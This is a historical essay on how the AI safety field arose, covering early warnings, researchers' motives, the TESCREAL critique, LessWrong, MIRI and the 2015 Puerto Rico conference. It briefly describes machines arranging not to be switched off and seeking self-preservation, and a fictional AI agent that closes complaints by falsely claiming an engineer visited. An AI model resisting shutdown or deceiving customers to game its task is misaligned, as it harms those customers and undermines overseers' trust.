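Wiener is a more convincing case of separate discovery because he started from feedback control and a checkers program, although he and Turing both knew Butler's work. Weld and Etzioni started from Asimov and their own software, and cited neither Wiener nor the other three mathematicians. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, also thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. In remarks quoted in *The Mind of the Machine*, he left open whether people could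 keep control of such machines. The general worry therefore had at least three fairly separate origins before 2000.

The specific arguments had precursors too. The machine Good described in 1970 could already arrange not to be switched off, although he did not give Omohundro's general reason why it would. He also remarked that someone must give machines the aim of serving people, which implies that intelligence alone would not supply it. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a computer program in Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) comes to seek self-preservation and resources as means to other ends. The mathematics was also available by 1994, when Weld and Etzioni described utility functions as a widely adopted way to represent what an agent should prefer, but rejected them mainly because they required too much computation. Someone else would probably have combined these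 ideas eventually. Without Yudkowsky, though, the field might never have had his more distinctive theory of what a friendly machine should value.

Omohundro, Legg and Russell are less clear cases. Omohundro drew on the economic theory of rational choice, but he had spoken at a Singularity Institute conference in 2007, and he thanked both Yudkowsky and Shane Legg in his 2008 paper for discussing the ideas. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came to the subject from a mathematical theory of ideal agents, and he ended his 2008 doctoral thesis by considering the dangers of superintelligence. Both had their own technical reasons for concern, but they were already in touch with the people whose influence is in question, so their work is weaker evidence that the concern would have arisen without those people.

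Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, has a stronger claim to have started independently. In the mid-1990s, several years before the Singularity Institute opened, he and Peter Norvig asked in the first edition of their standard AI textbook what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. By the third edition, in 2009, the book discussed both Friendly AI and Omohundro's drives, so Russell had read other people's answers before he became a prominent advocate of safety research.

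The best test of what established AI researchers would have done by themselves is the panel that Eric Horvitz convened in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Etzioni but not Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Omohundro, Legg or Russell. However, the panel had been exposed to earlier warnings. AAAI cited public and scientific anxieties about AI as a reason for the study, the panellists reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, and Horvitz told a journalist about Good's work.

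Most panellists doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control would happen. Horvitz and Selman report that the group assigned to the question suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. They also report a shared view that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some panellists wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion more precisely. Without outside influence, these researchers might well have supported work on reliable software, but in 2009 they showed little sign of starting a field about losing control of advanced AI.

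*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes how the panel led to a permanent programme at Stanford. Horvitz proposed the programme in early 2014 and the university accepted in June, a month before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Loss of control was one of 18 suggested topics, and Horvitz thought research might show either how to prevent it or that it could not happen. So mainstream AI researchers had a way into the subject that did not depend on Bostrom's book, though it was slower and gave the danger much less emphasis. About five years after the panel, Selman, who had co-chaired it, wrote that many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. One of his suggestions was "Friendly AI by design", which he credited to Russell, although the term "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's.

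A statement of the danger was necessary, but almost trivially so, because nobody can organise research on a problem that no one has stated. Several people could have supplied one. Good's version was in print for 35 years before the Singularity Institute opened, which is strong evidence that a good argument was not enough to create a field.

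## The values and motives of the people who joined

Unusual values may explain why some people eventually founded organisations to act on warnings like Good's when most of his readers did not. Many early members of the field were transhumanists, and many later ones were effective altruists or longtermists. But people also joined because they were afraid, found the problem interesting, or were offered a job. The more ordinary a motive is, the more people could have acted on it, and the easier it would have been to replace those who did.

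### Six motives

Transhumanists want people to use technology to change themselves radically, for example to live indefinitely or become far more intelligent. Some expect a superintelligent machine to invent what they need, which gives them a strong reason to want one built, and to want it built safely, because a machine that killed everyone would end their hopes too. The Singularity Institute, for example, first tried to speed up AI and then turned to studying its dangers. In a public discussion transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the philosopher Émile Torres says that Yudkowsky became more anxious about superintelligence in the early 2000s. Torres is a former longtermist who now criticises the movement.

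An AFP report in The Standard traces the moral idea behind effective altruism to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that if people should ruin their clothes to save a drowning child, they should also give up comforts to save lives abroad. Effective altruists also ask where an extra hour or dollar would help most. A neglected problem can look especially attractive because nobody has yet done the easiest useful work on it. This reasoning leads people to AI safety only if they also think the danger is serious and research could reduce it, but it does not require much concern for the distant future. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed effective altruists, and its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes their views of longtermism as seemingly lukewarm.

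Longtermists also count the people who may live in the far future. Suppose one researcher's career would lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. On average, that would save 800 of the eight billion people alive today and, if a trillion more people could live in the future, make 100,000 of those lives possible. Someone who cared only about living people would already have a good reason to do the work. But if the career lowered the chance by only one in ten billion, the averages would fall to 0.8 living people and 100 future ones. Longtermism therefore makes the most difference to people who think that the danger is unlikely or that their own contribution would be tiny.

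People don't need unusual moral views to fear a disaster that they believe might come within their lifetime. Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence by 2030 gave them grounds for that belief. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, appealed to the same fear in 2026 when he left the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". But fear for oneself does little to explain why anyone would do the research for low pay. The researcher in the first example improves her own chance of survival by one in ten million, which is little compensation for a smaller salary. A frightened person has a reason to want someone to do the work, but to do it herself, she probably also needs to care about other people, enjoy the work or earn a living from it.

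People can join the field out of curiosity or ambition without holding any particular moral view. A person can enjoy working out how a neural network represents information without thinking about extinction. Ambitious people need jobs to pursue, and the field had hardly any in 2000. By 2026 there were many more, and someone quoted in a discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* described most AI safety fellowships as internship programmes for the AI companies.

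| Motive | Moral premise | Belief about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Hope for a transformed future | Radically changing human beings would be good | Advanced AI could bring this about or prevent it |
| Concern for future generations | People who may live in the far future matter greatly | Work done now could affect whether they ever live |
| Doing the most good | People should help strangers as effectively as they can | AI safety does more good than other available work |
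| Fear of disaster | The deaths of people now alive would be terrible | A disaster may come within decades |
| Scientific curiosity | None | The problems are interesting |
| Career | None | Someone will pay for the work |

Most people would reject or at least question the moral premises of transhumanism and longtermism, but many would accept a mild version of effective altruism's premise, even if they rarely acted on it. In the early years, though, fear of disaster also required the unusual belief that machines would become dangerous within one's lifetime.

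### What researchers have reported

Nonlinear, an organisation that supports work on AI safety, interviewed eleven researchers about how they entered the field. Scott Emmons became interested in utilitarianism after reading Singer in his first year of college. He already wanted to do research, and *Superintelligence* and the advice of 80,000 Hours led him towards AI safety. While working on machine learning at IBM, Ondrej Bajgar attended large AI conferences and gradually became worried that AI researchers were moving fast without considering the long-term effects. John Wentworth was a data scientist who became fascinated by the nature of agency, at first without connecting it to AI, and later received a grant to work on AI safety.

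All eleven people Nonlinear interviewed were familiar with effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in one of them. Some took up related research before AI safety. Vael Gates, a neuroscience student, came to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI through an interest in computer models of the mind, and learned about both movements and AI safety there. Ethan Perez took up machine learning because 80,000 Hours suggested that it could be useful. He enjoyed his first project and moved towards safety during his doctorate, particularly after reading a technical paper on debate between AI systems. Nonlinear warns that its interviewees were not a random sample and that survivorship bias may affect the results.

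In a much larger survey, Open Philanthropy asked people in longtermist work what had influenced them. It invited 242 people between September and November 2020, and 217 replied. Many worked or planned to work on AI risk, but others had chosen biosecurity or building up the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy's advisers recommended people whose careers they thought would do a great deal of good. They also looked for people who knew effective altruism, or someone in the community, well enough that such a long and personal questionnaire wouldn't seem strange.

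Respondents listed influences since their teenage years, then chose the four that had most increased the good they expected to do. Open Philanthropy judged that about 45–50% of the resulting 867 listings were clearly related to effective altruism or neighbouring ideas and communities. The others included supportive families and a naturally altruistic outlook.

The wording of the survey question probably favoured unusual influences. Open Philanthropy asked what had set respondents apart from people with similar abilities and backgrounds, such as siblings and classmates, and told them to leave out anything that was true of most of these peers. If a respondent needed an interesting job as much as her classmates did, that need might have been essential to her choice but missing from her answer.

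People also found it hard to rank their influences consistently. Later in the survey, Open Philanthropy showed them a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places and asked which three had helped most. In a sample of 50 respondents, about 20% ranked an item they had earlier left out of their top factors above one they had included. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents saw the list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they answered freely. It advises readers to mostly ignore its own ranking, partly because it ran the survey and the answers were not anonymous.

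After choosing their top factors, respondents to the survey were asked whether "another event" would have had a similar impact if the actual one had not happened. The published account of the main results gives this wording but no figures for the answers. Such figures would show how easily respondents thought they could have found the work by another route, but they would be much weaker evidence of who would have done the work if the respondents had never found it.

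Eli Rose, who wrote up the survey, describes it as primarily data about success stories. It provides very little information about people who began moving towards longtermist work but turned away, or who might have started under different conditions. It also reveals little about the field's founders, because respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015 on average. Rose thinks most of the influences they reported took effect between 2015 and 2018.

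AE Studio later surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom it recruited with a post on LessWrong. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report that the researchers valued compassion highly and tradition little. About 55% called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four were conservative. The researchers also scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions. Berg and colleagues suggest this trait may be part of what draws people to AI safety, but thinking about catastrophe every day could also make people more anxious.

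More than 70% of the researchers AE Studio surveyed had extremely low discount rates, which Berg and colleagues consider natural for longtermists. However, the survey measured this by having people choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later, and someone can wait patiently for money but care little about people who will live in a thousand years. Compassion does not distinguish longtermists either, since people who worry about those alive today also have it. AE Studio measured personality and opinions but did not ask why people had joined. Only about 40% had been involved for two years or more, so most joined when the field already offered jobs.

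### Why members' answers cannot show that their values were necessary

A survey of members can disprove the claim that everyone who joins must have a certain value if even one member lacks that value, but it cannot prove that the value was necessary.

Even if most AI safety researchers are longtermists, the field might not have needed longtermists to fill its posts. Suppose that 300 people could do the research and would accept a job in it. A hundred are longtermists, and the other 200 care only about people alive today. Employers advertise on forums that longtermists read, and they hire 90 longtermists and 10 of the others. A survey would then find that 90% of researchers are longtermists, but employers could have filled all 100 posts from the other 200 people.

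Now suppose that only ten people without longtermist views would ever have taken such a job, and the field has recruited them all. A survey would again find that 90% of members are longtermists, but without them the field would lose nine-tenths of its researchers. Nobody could tell these two situations apart by questioning members. Open Philanthropy and AE Studio also found respondents through effective altruist contacts and LessWrong, so their samples probably exaggerate how common those communities' values are among researchers.

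By 2025, many AI experts were concerned about catastrophic risks without knowing much of the early field's theory. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, including academics, people in industry and safety researchers. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the founders' central arguments. However, agreeing with a survey statement takes little commitment, and most of these experts had not made the problem their career. The result is also weak evidence of how many people would have been willing to work on it in 2000.

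### Gebru and Torres on eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres are much more critical of the field's values. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians formed the first organised transhumanist movement, singularitarians expect an intelligence explosion, and cosmists hope to colonise space and re-engineer the universe. Gebru and Torres regard all seven as one bundle of overlapping ideologies. They mainly want to explain the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do almost any intellectual task, but they see efforts to prevent an AGI catastrophe as part of the same movement.

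*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traces the values behind much of the push for AGI through transhumanism to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Early eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children, and Torres says that some of them went on to imagine a species superior to humanity. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, modern transhumanists took up this goal and proposed to achieve it with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI. Torres notes that Bostrom, who took part in the Extropian movement, first defined existential risk in terms of transhumanism, then expanded the definition a year later to include utilitarian considerations.

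Gebru and Torres also argue that the discriminatory attitudes of the early eugenicists are still found throughout these movements, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their 2024 paper. They cite offensive statements by prominent members, a preoccupation with IQ, and support for the writer Charles Murray, whose work they consider racist. They add that companies talk about existential risk to avoid responsibility for harm they are already causing. They accept that not everyone who works on AGI holds these views.

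The claim about origins is strongest where it connects the field to transhumanism. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both belonged to transhumanist circles, and transhumanists were discussing superintelligence before the field had any organisations. The connection to eugenics is more disputed. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, a defence of longtermism, calls it "farcical" to say that transhumanism is the same as eugenics, but accepts that some longtermist proposals could worsen inequality. *Against TESCREALISM* replies that effective altruism goes back to the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord and did not come from eugenics. Torres also objects to effective altruism on other grounds, including Singer's writing on disabled newborns, but these objections do not establish a common origin.

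The worry about losing control of machines did not depend on eugenicists, even if they invented transhumanism. Wiener arrived at it by thinking about feedback and a checkers program. One also cannot infer what people believe today from the history of an idea they use. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical concept of correlation, which scientists of all political views now use.

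What researchers now write and do would be better evidence of their present beliefs. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) build on Gebru and Torres's account and test part of it. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on titles and abstracts. 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

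These figures are good evidence that safety researchers seldom study racial harm, but the method sharpens the contrast. Silva and Oduro put each paper in a single category and defined discrimination as a subject of AI ethics, so a paper mainly about racial bias would not count as safety research. The figures also don't explain why safety researchers neglect the subject. Prejudice is one possible reason, but researchers may also leave discrimination to people in a neighbouring field who already study it.

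The field's subjects have changed considerably. Foundations and strategy made up 67% of the events that *A genealogy of AI safety* traces in 2005–2013 but only 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. The topic of a project does not reveal its author's motives. A researcher can test a model for dangerous abilities without wanting to create a superior species, though some people may run the same tests because they hope for a transhumanist future.

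Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the term can help outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cost lives, but both believe that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan objects, however, that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the seven ideologies as accepting the rest, although many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) makes a related distinction between the general concept of AI safety and particular conceptions of it. On this view, the ideas Gebru and Torres criticise belong to one conception, and people who reject them can develop another.

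Brennan's example also shows that the TESCREAL argument does not fully explain safety research. If Yudkowsky and Andreessen share the ideology, it cannot by itself explain why Yudkowsky fears AI and Andreessen wants to accelerate it. Torres similarly says that the wider movement's two camps differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone. Safety research therefore depended on a belief that AI was dangerous as well as on a vision of the future.

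People also disagree about how small a risk must be before longtermist values become decisive. Gebru recalls someone explaining, more than ten years earlier, that even a tiny chance of extinction made AI the most important problem because so many people might live in the future. Brennan replies that hardly anyone devotes their life to a one-in-a-billion risk, and that people who worry about AI generally expect it to become extremely powerful well before 2100. If Brennan is right, most of these people disagree with their critics about facts, and many would have enough reason to act without longtermism.

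### What the values explain

Values were probably the main reason people joined the field when the work paid little and damaged their reputations. Gebru, a critic of the movement, remembers its members as a fringe group when many AI researchers laughed at warnings like Elon Musk's. People who wanted money or status had better options, and curious people could find interesting problems elsewhere in AI. Those who hoped superintelligence would transform human life, or felt a duty to prevent extinction, had a reason to accept the low pay and harm to their reputations.

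Effective altruism came too late to explain the founding of the Singularity Institute. Torres dates the word "longtermism" to 2017, although some people held similar views much earlier. Transhumanism is a more likely explanation, perhaps because people who hoped for superintelligence had a reason to think seriously about what it would do. Most people in 2000 would have considered superintelligence science fiction.

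Even without transhumanist values, someone who believed Vinge's forecast and had ordinary concern for other people would have had enough reason to start the same work. None of these people founded an organisation before 2000, so they were apparently rare or lacked something else they needed. Transhumanist values may therefore have made the field appear earlier. Effective altruism may have had a similar effect on donors. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* credits Coefficient Giving's links to the movement with helping to put the funder years ahead on AI safety.

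This explanation would be weaker if letters, job applications or forum posts from the 1990s and early 2000s showed that people without these values had offered to work on the problem for little or no money. Evidence that such people had read the same arguments and taken the danger seriously, but still chose other careers because of the pay or the stigma, would strengthen it.

Longtermism more specifically helps explain why the field put extinction first. Someone who counts only the living would consider a disaster that kills all eight billion people twice as bad as one that kills half of them. A longtermist who expects a trillion future people, and thinks the survivors of the smaller disaster would recover, would consider extinction about 250 times as bad. This gives longtermists a reason to concentrate on extinction even when smaller disasters are much more likely.

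But a person who thinks extinction is likely would also prioritize it over smaller disasters, whatever she believes about future generations. A survey could separate the two explanations by comparing researchers who give the same probability of extinction but disagree about longtermism. If both groups gave extinction the same priority, longtermism would not explain why researchers prioritize it now, though it might still explain how the early field came to do so.

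## The online communities and institutes that gathered researchers

In the early 2000s, people who feared advanced AI, or hoped for it, lived far apart, and no university department hired anyone to study AI safety. They could do little together until they met, first through email lists and then through a website and a few small non-profits. Many of them took part in several of these.

### From email lists to LessWrong

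The Extropians' list, where Yudkowsky debated with Vinge in 1998, also connected him with Bostrom. In May 2001 Yudkowsky told its members that hearing Bostrom's paper on existential risks presented had made him feel slightly sick, and he urged them to read it. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) four years later. Since the founders of the two earliest institutes belonged to the same small circle, the existence of two institutes is weak evidence that people who didn't know each other would have started the field independently.

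Yudkowsky also ran SL4, a smaller mailing list for people who already took superintelligence seriously. In April 2003 he told its members that a shortage of people was holding the Singularity Institute back, and that he did not expect to find the right ones by advertising a job. He was thinking of writing a book on how to reason well. "Movements often start around books; we don't have our book yet," he wrote. He thought the people he wanted probably cared about reasoning already, and that newcomers without some training in it would misinterpret the institute's ideas.

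Yudkowsky eventually wrote a long series of blog posts, known as the Sequences, and LessWrong grew up around them. *From Paperclips to Bombs* describes the site as a primary hub for discussion of AI risk for more than a decade. The rationalist community began partly as a way to recruit people to work on AI. Yudkowsky's message is unusually good evidence of his intentions because he sent it before anyone knew how the plan would turn out, but it does not show how many of those people would have found the subject anyway.

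The Singularity Institute also recruited in person at the Singularity Summit, a public conference it held yearly from 2006 to 2012. Yudkowsky started the conference with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. In 2013 the institute, by then called MIRI, cut back on public outreach and concentrated on mathematical research. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Muehlhauser, its executive director from 2011 to 2015, with improving the institute's relations with donors, effective altruists and AI researchers.

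Another non-profit, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), grew out of the LessWrong community and ran workshops on reasoning. The physicist Max Tegmark called CFAR instrumental in creating the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which he and four others founded in March 2014. Four of the five founders had attended CFAR's workshops. Tegmark said that seeing so many talented, idealistic people there had given him confidence that the new institute could succeed.

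The workshops may have mattered less than this suggests. Tegmark and another FLI founder, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, had already set up a different institute together. A third founder, Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype, traced his concern about AI to first encountering Yudkowsky's writing, according to the Huffington Post's *Future of AI at SciFoo 2015*. He also co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price (CSER, 2017). These founders had other ways to meet and other reasons to act, so CFAR probably affected when they started FLI and whom they recruited more than whether they could have started it.

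### Doing the work of a university department

Early AI safety researchers had no university department to advertise jobs, teach newcomers the field's vocabulary, assess their work and recommend them to employers, so they had to find other ways to do these things.

Nate Soares is a good example of how MIRI found people. He went to one of its workshops in December 2013 while working at Google, and MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards. As he recalls in MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, he wrote a dozen papers over the following year, half of them as the main author. Eighteen months after the workshop, he took over from Muehlhauser as head of the institute. No university would have promoted someone so quickly in a subject he had just taken up, but MIRI had few people to choose from.

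LessWrong gave its readers a common vocabulary. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, argued that its main value was to keep people in a single conversation. Most participants had read the same posts, so they could use shorthand, build on arguments the group had already accepted, and expect someone to answer an objection. This shared background also made the discussion hard for outsiders to follow.

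The forums also let people judge one another's research. Journals seldom publish half-finished results, and few of their reviewers would have known the subject. MIRI therefore opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, where researchers could post partial results and get comments from the few people working on the same problems. Employers could also read an applicant's posts instead of a transcript.

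Genetic toxicologists came together through a learned society and the information centre at Oak Ridge, without a website or a movement devoted to rationality. But they already had jobs as geneticists, so their society only had to redirect people whom universities had trained and paid. The people who gathered around LessWrong were often students or programmers with no professional reason to study AI risk. A field that starts outside the universities probably does need a place where such people can meet and show what they can do, but that place didn't have to be LessWrong.

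### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI held its first big conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan on 2–5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven people on the scientific organising committee, including all three founders of DeepMind, the two researchers who wrote the standard AI textbook, and Horvitz and Selman, who had led the AAAI panel six years earlier. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* calls MIRI a co-organiser, but FLI lists no MIRI staff among the organisers. FLI credits Tallinn, CSER and itself with funding and support.

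About 80 people attended the FLI conference. A LessWrong post, *Slides online from The Future of AI*, noted that the list of attendees included many famous names alongside others the site's readers would know. Of the 79 people named in the group photograph, about a dozen worked or had worked with MIRI or FHI. Most of the rest were professors, company researchers, economists and lawyers. FLI invited no journalists and barred attendees from repeating what others had said without the speaker's permission.

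The four themes were law, economics, how and when people might create human-level AI, and its long-term future. On the second afternoon, Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Yudkowsky and Vinge, who had argued about the same question by email 17 years earlier, then joined a panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. Guests also had more than two hours free on each of the two full days to talk on the beach.

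Some of the least famous guests later became important to the field. *The Future of AI* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's booklet of participants' biographies, lists Paul Christiano as a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, Owain Evans as finishing a doctorate in philosophy at MIT, and Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, as studying statistics at Harvard. Christiano later worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where the evaluation group METR began. Ilya Sutskever and Musk, who helped found OpenAI in December 2015, were both in the photograph. The guest list shows that these people had the chance to talk, but we can't tell from it whether they did.

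The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported that essentially everyone at the conference had signed an open letter by the end, calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Russell, Tegmark and FHI's Daniel Dewey wrote the first draft of the research priorities attached to the letter. The list cited MIRI's technical papers at length, including six that Soares wrote in preparation for the conference. Musk gave $10 million for research, and FLI received nearly 300 grant applications.

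The people who handled those applications already knew one another. Howie Lempel, who had attended the conference, reviewed the first round for Open Philanthropy with help from Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. In 2013, Amodei and Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky had met with MIRI's staff to discuss the institute's strategy. Within about two years, Dewey helped write the research priorities, helped FLI run the competition for the first grants based on them, and joined Open Philanthropy, a much larger donor, to oversee its work on AI risk.

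Soares thought the conference was the turning point. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), he recalled arriving ready to argue that superintelligent machines posed a serious risk and finding that most people already agreed there was work to do. He estimated that fewer than five people had been working full time on alignment a year earlier. However, he was writing to MIRI's supporters the day before a fundraiser, and he told them that their early support had made this progress possible.

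The signatures are also poor evidence of what the signatories thought about superintelligence, because the organisers had chosen the guests and few AI researchers would refuse to sign a letter in favour of beneficial AI. Some may have been worried before they arrived. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes Russell, who found that senior people who had never expressed concern in public were privately taking the problem very seriously. If there were many such people, the conference mainly showed researchers that respected colleagues shared their concern, rather than persuading them of it.

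Either effect could have made the field grow sooner. More people could have produced the second, though, because anyone with enough standing could have brought worried researchers together. Horvitz had that standing, and his programme at Stanford was already under way, but he was less likely to have put Yudkowsky on a panel or attached MIRI's research agenda to the result.

### Careers, forums and fellowships

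In the summer of 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had three researchers. To find more, it planned six workshops and, with the Center for Applied Rationality, a summer programme for computer scientists and mathematicians. By mid-July, two more researchers had agreed to join. Larger organisations have since taken over most of this work.

80,000 Hours, the careers charity, directs people to jobs in AI safety. The Alignment Forum, a more selective branch of LessWrong, replaced MIRI's research forum. MATS (the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme) pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers. In late 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reported that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's.

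Some of these applicants probably applied to several programmes or more than once, so the number of people interested in the field may have grown less than twentyfold. Even so, the shortage of suitable people that Yudkowsky described at the Singularity Institute in 2003 has largely reversed, and there are now far more applicants than mentors and places. If MATS closed, most of its applicants would look for another way into the field, whereas a talented programmer who missed LessWrong in 2010 might never have heard that the work existed.

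### Ahmed and colleagues on the network

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton University began to trace the network's influence in spring 2022. Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang collaborated with Ahmed on this project and a related one, according to Princeton CITP, the centre where they worked. Their study appeared in 2024 in an issue of the journal *First Monday* about AI and power. Hendrix (2024) discusses that journal issue in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

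*From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023) traces the links between the main texts on existential risk and both longtermism and effective altruism. It also identifies the research, fellowships, institutions and community groups that the field's funders paid for, and describes what came of the money. It concludes that several overlapping communities had become a single epistemic community, which sustained itself through the way it recruited people and produced knowledge.

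They studied four parts of this community:

- **Forums and career advice.** A student who has read *Superintelligence* can find people to discuss it with on a forum, and then use 80,000 Hours to look for a job in alignment.
- **Forecasting.** Funders hire forecasters to predict, for example, when a model will reach a certain score on a test. If a model gets there early, some people in the field take this as a reason to spend more on safety.
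- **Research.** Topics include unexpected abilities in larger models, alignment with human values and resistance to rare disasters, along with a broad category that covers privacy, cybersecurity and algorithmic bias.
- **Prizes.** Competitions offer up to $1 million for papers or code. Organisers increasingly attach them to academic computer science conferences, to bring the subject into the mainstream.

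Ahmed found that most advocates of AI safety belonged to communities built around effective altruism, existential risk or longtermism. A growing number of newcomers did not, but they still had to pass through institutions that these older communities had shaped. She therefore asked whether the founding ideas would remain central, and how essential they were to what the field means by safety. She worried that these ideas might crowd out other points of view.

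The group's method of starting from grants suits a study of how the network operates, but it makes the network look more complete than it is. Researchers who use it will mostly find people the donors support and will miss, for example, an engineer who tests models on an ordinary university salary. Ahmed also counts LessWrong as an effective altruist forum, although it began as a rationalist site.

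The newcomers do the research without holding the founding ideas, which partly answers Ahmed's question about the present. But they joined a field that already had jobs, mentors and grants, so they are much weaker evidence about how the field could have started.

### Insularity

Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, has criticised the field for cutting itself off from other researchers. Safety researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often work, live and go out with one another. Alex Altair, who had recently chosen members for a new research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. To join the Alignment Forum, even people who work on alignment professionally must first earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong.

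Researchers can share work online faster than through academic conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even fast conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is too slow for work on the newest models. But researchers who rarely meet outsiders can miss what others already know. Some specialists in language processing complained that trainees in interpretability kept reinventing existing methods. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared the old academic distrust of alignment to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

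Roytburg and Miller found signs of the same problem in their study of co-authors, both among safety specialists and among the field's critics. About 74% of collaborations involving a safety specialist were with another safety specialist, compared with 68% for ethics specialists. 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two groups. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations that stayed within one group rose from 83% to 91%. Ethics specialists, who focus on present-day harm, collaborate with each other almost as much as safety specialists do, so the rationalist community's customs cannot fully explain the problem.

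Insularity also makes it harder to identify people who could have taken the founders' place, because someone who reaches similar conclusions independently will either learn the community's vocabulary or go unnoticed.

### Whether anyone could have replaced Yudkowsky and Bostrom

In 2025 the researcher David Manheim published a story on LessWrong about a world where nobody plays the role that Yudkowsky or Bostrom played. In the story, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom or to the people who in reality came to lead DeepMind and OpenAI. Senior scientists such as Russell and Geoffrey Hinton never become worried, and people regard human-level AI as science fiction. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Manheim was answering people who blame Yudkowsky and effective altruists for speeding up AI and assume the world would otherwise have had more time to make it safe.

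In Manheim's story, engineers still develop neural networks, but they scale them up several years later than they did in reality. Cloud companies sell language models as office tools and leave safety to their customers. In 2025 a telephone company's AI agent learns to close complaints by telling customers that an engineer has already visited. The company apologises, and software firms respond with better monitoring screens. In 2026 a few laboratories start to study why systems pursue the wrong objective, because failures cost money. Companies then scale up quickly, and by 2028, when safety seems urgent, AI agents run so much of the economy that it may be too late.

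Manheim says that a story is not evidence. His story also breaks the minimal rewrite rule, because it removes several companies and the concerns of many scientists along with the two founders. One reader suggested that it might need more than one point of divergence. Some safety research still begins by 2026 in the story. The two founders are therefore necessary in it for a field that starts early and addresses loss of control, but not for a field to exist.

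Another reader replied that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement would look much more like ours, at least by 2025. Different people and companies would lead, and AI might be six months to a year behind. The reader pointed out that philosophy students already discussed thinking machines, films showed robots taking over, and forecasters such as Kurzweil predicted when computers would match people. Yudkowsky introduced some founders to funders, but many other people were looking for similar opportunities. The reader still expected less attention to doom and less work on alignment in that world.

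This reply is mainly about progress in AI, and the field's history supports it less well on safety. Most of the ideas on the reader's list had been familiar for decades before anyone founded an organisation to prevent loss of control. They help explain why engineers wanted to build intelligent machines, but evidently led few of them to study the dangers. Manheim answered that technologists do not notice risks by default, and that companies that began with safety in mind still behave very differently from those that did not.

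Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP at an effective altruism conference in October 2026 that "without those pioneers" nobody would take the issue very seriously even today (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Brandes had at first found the movement's interest in AI off-putting, so his remark is more a convert's tribute than a historical argument. Taken literally, it is hard to believe, because Horvitz arranged a long-term study that included loss of control, and Wiener had published his warning decades before the pioneers began.

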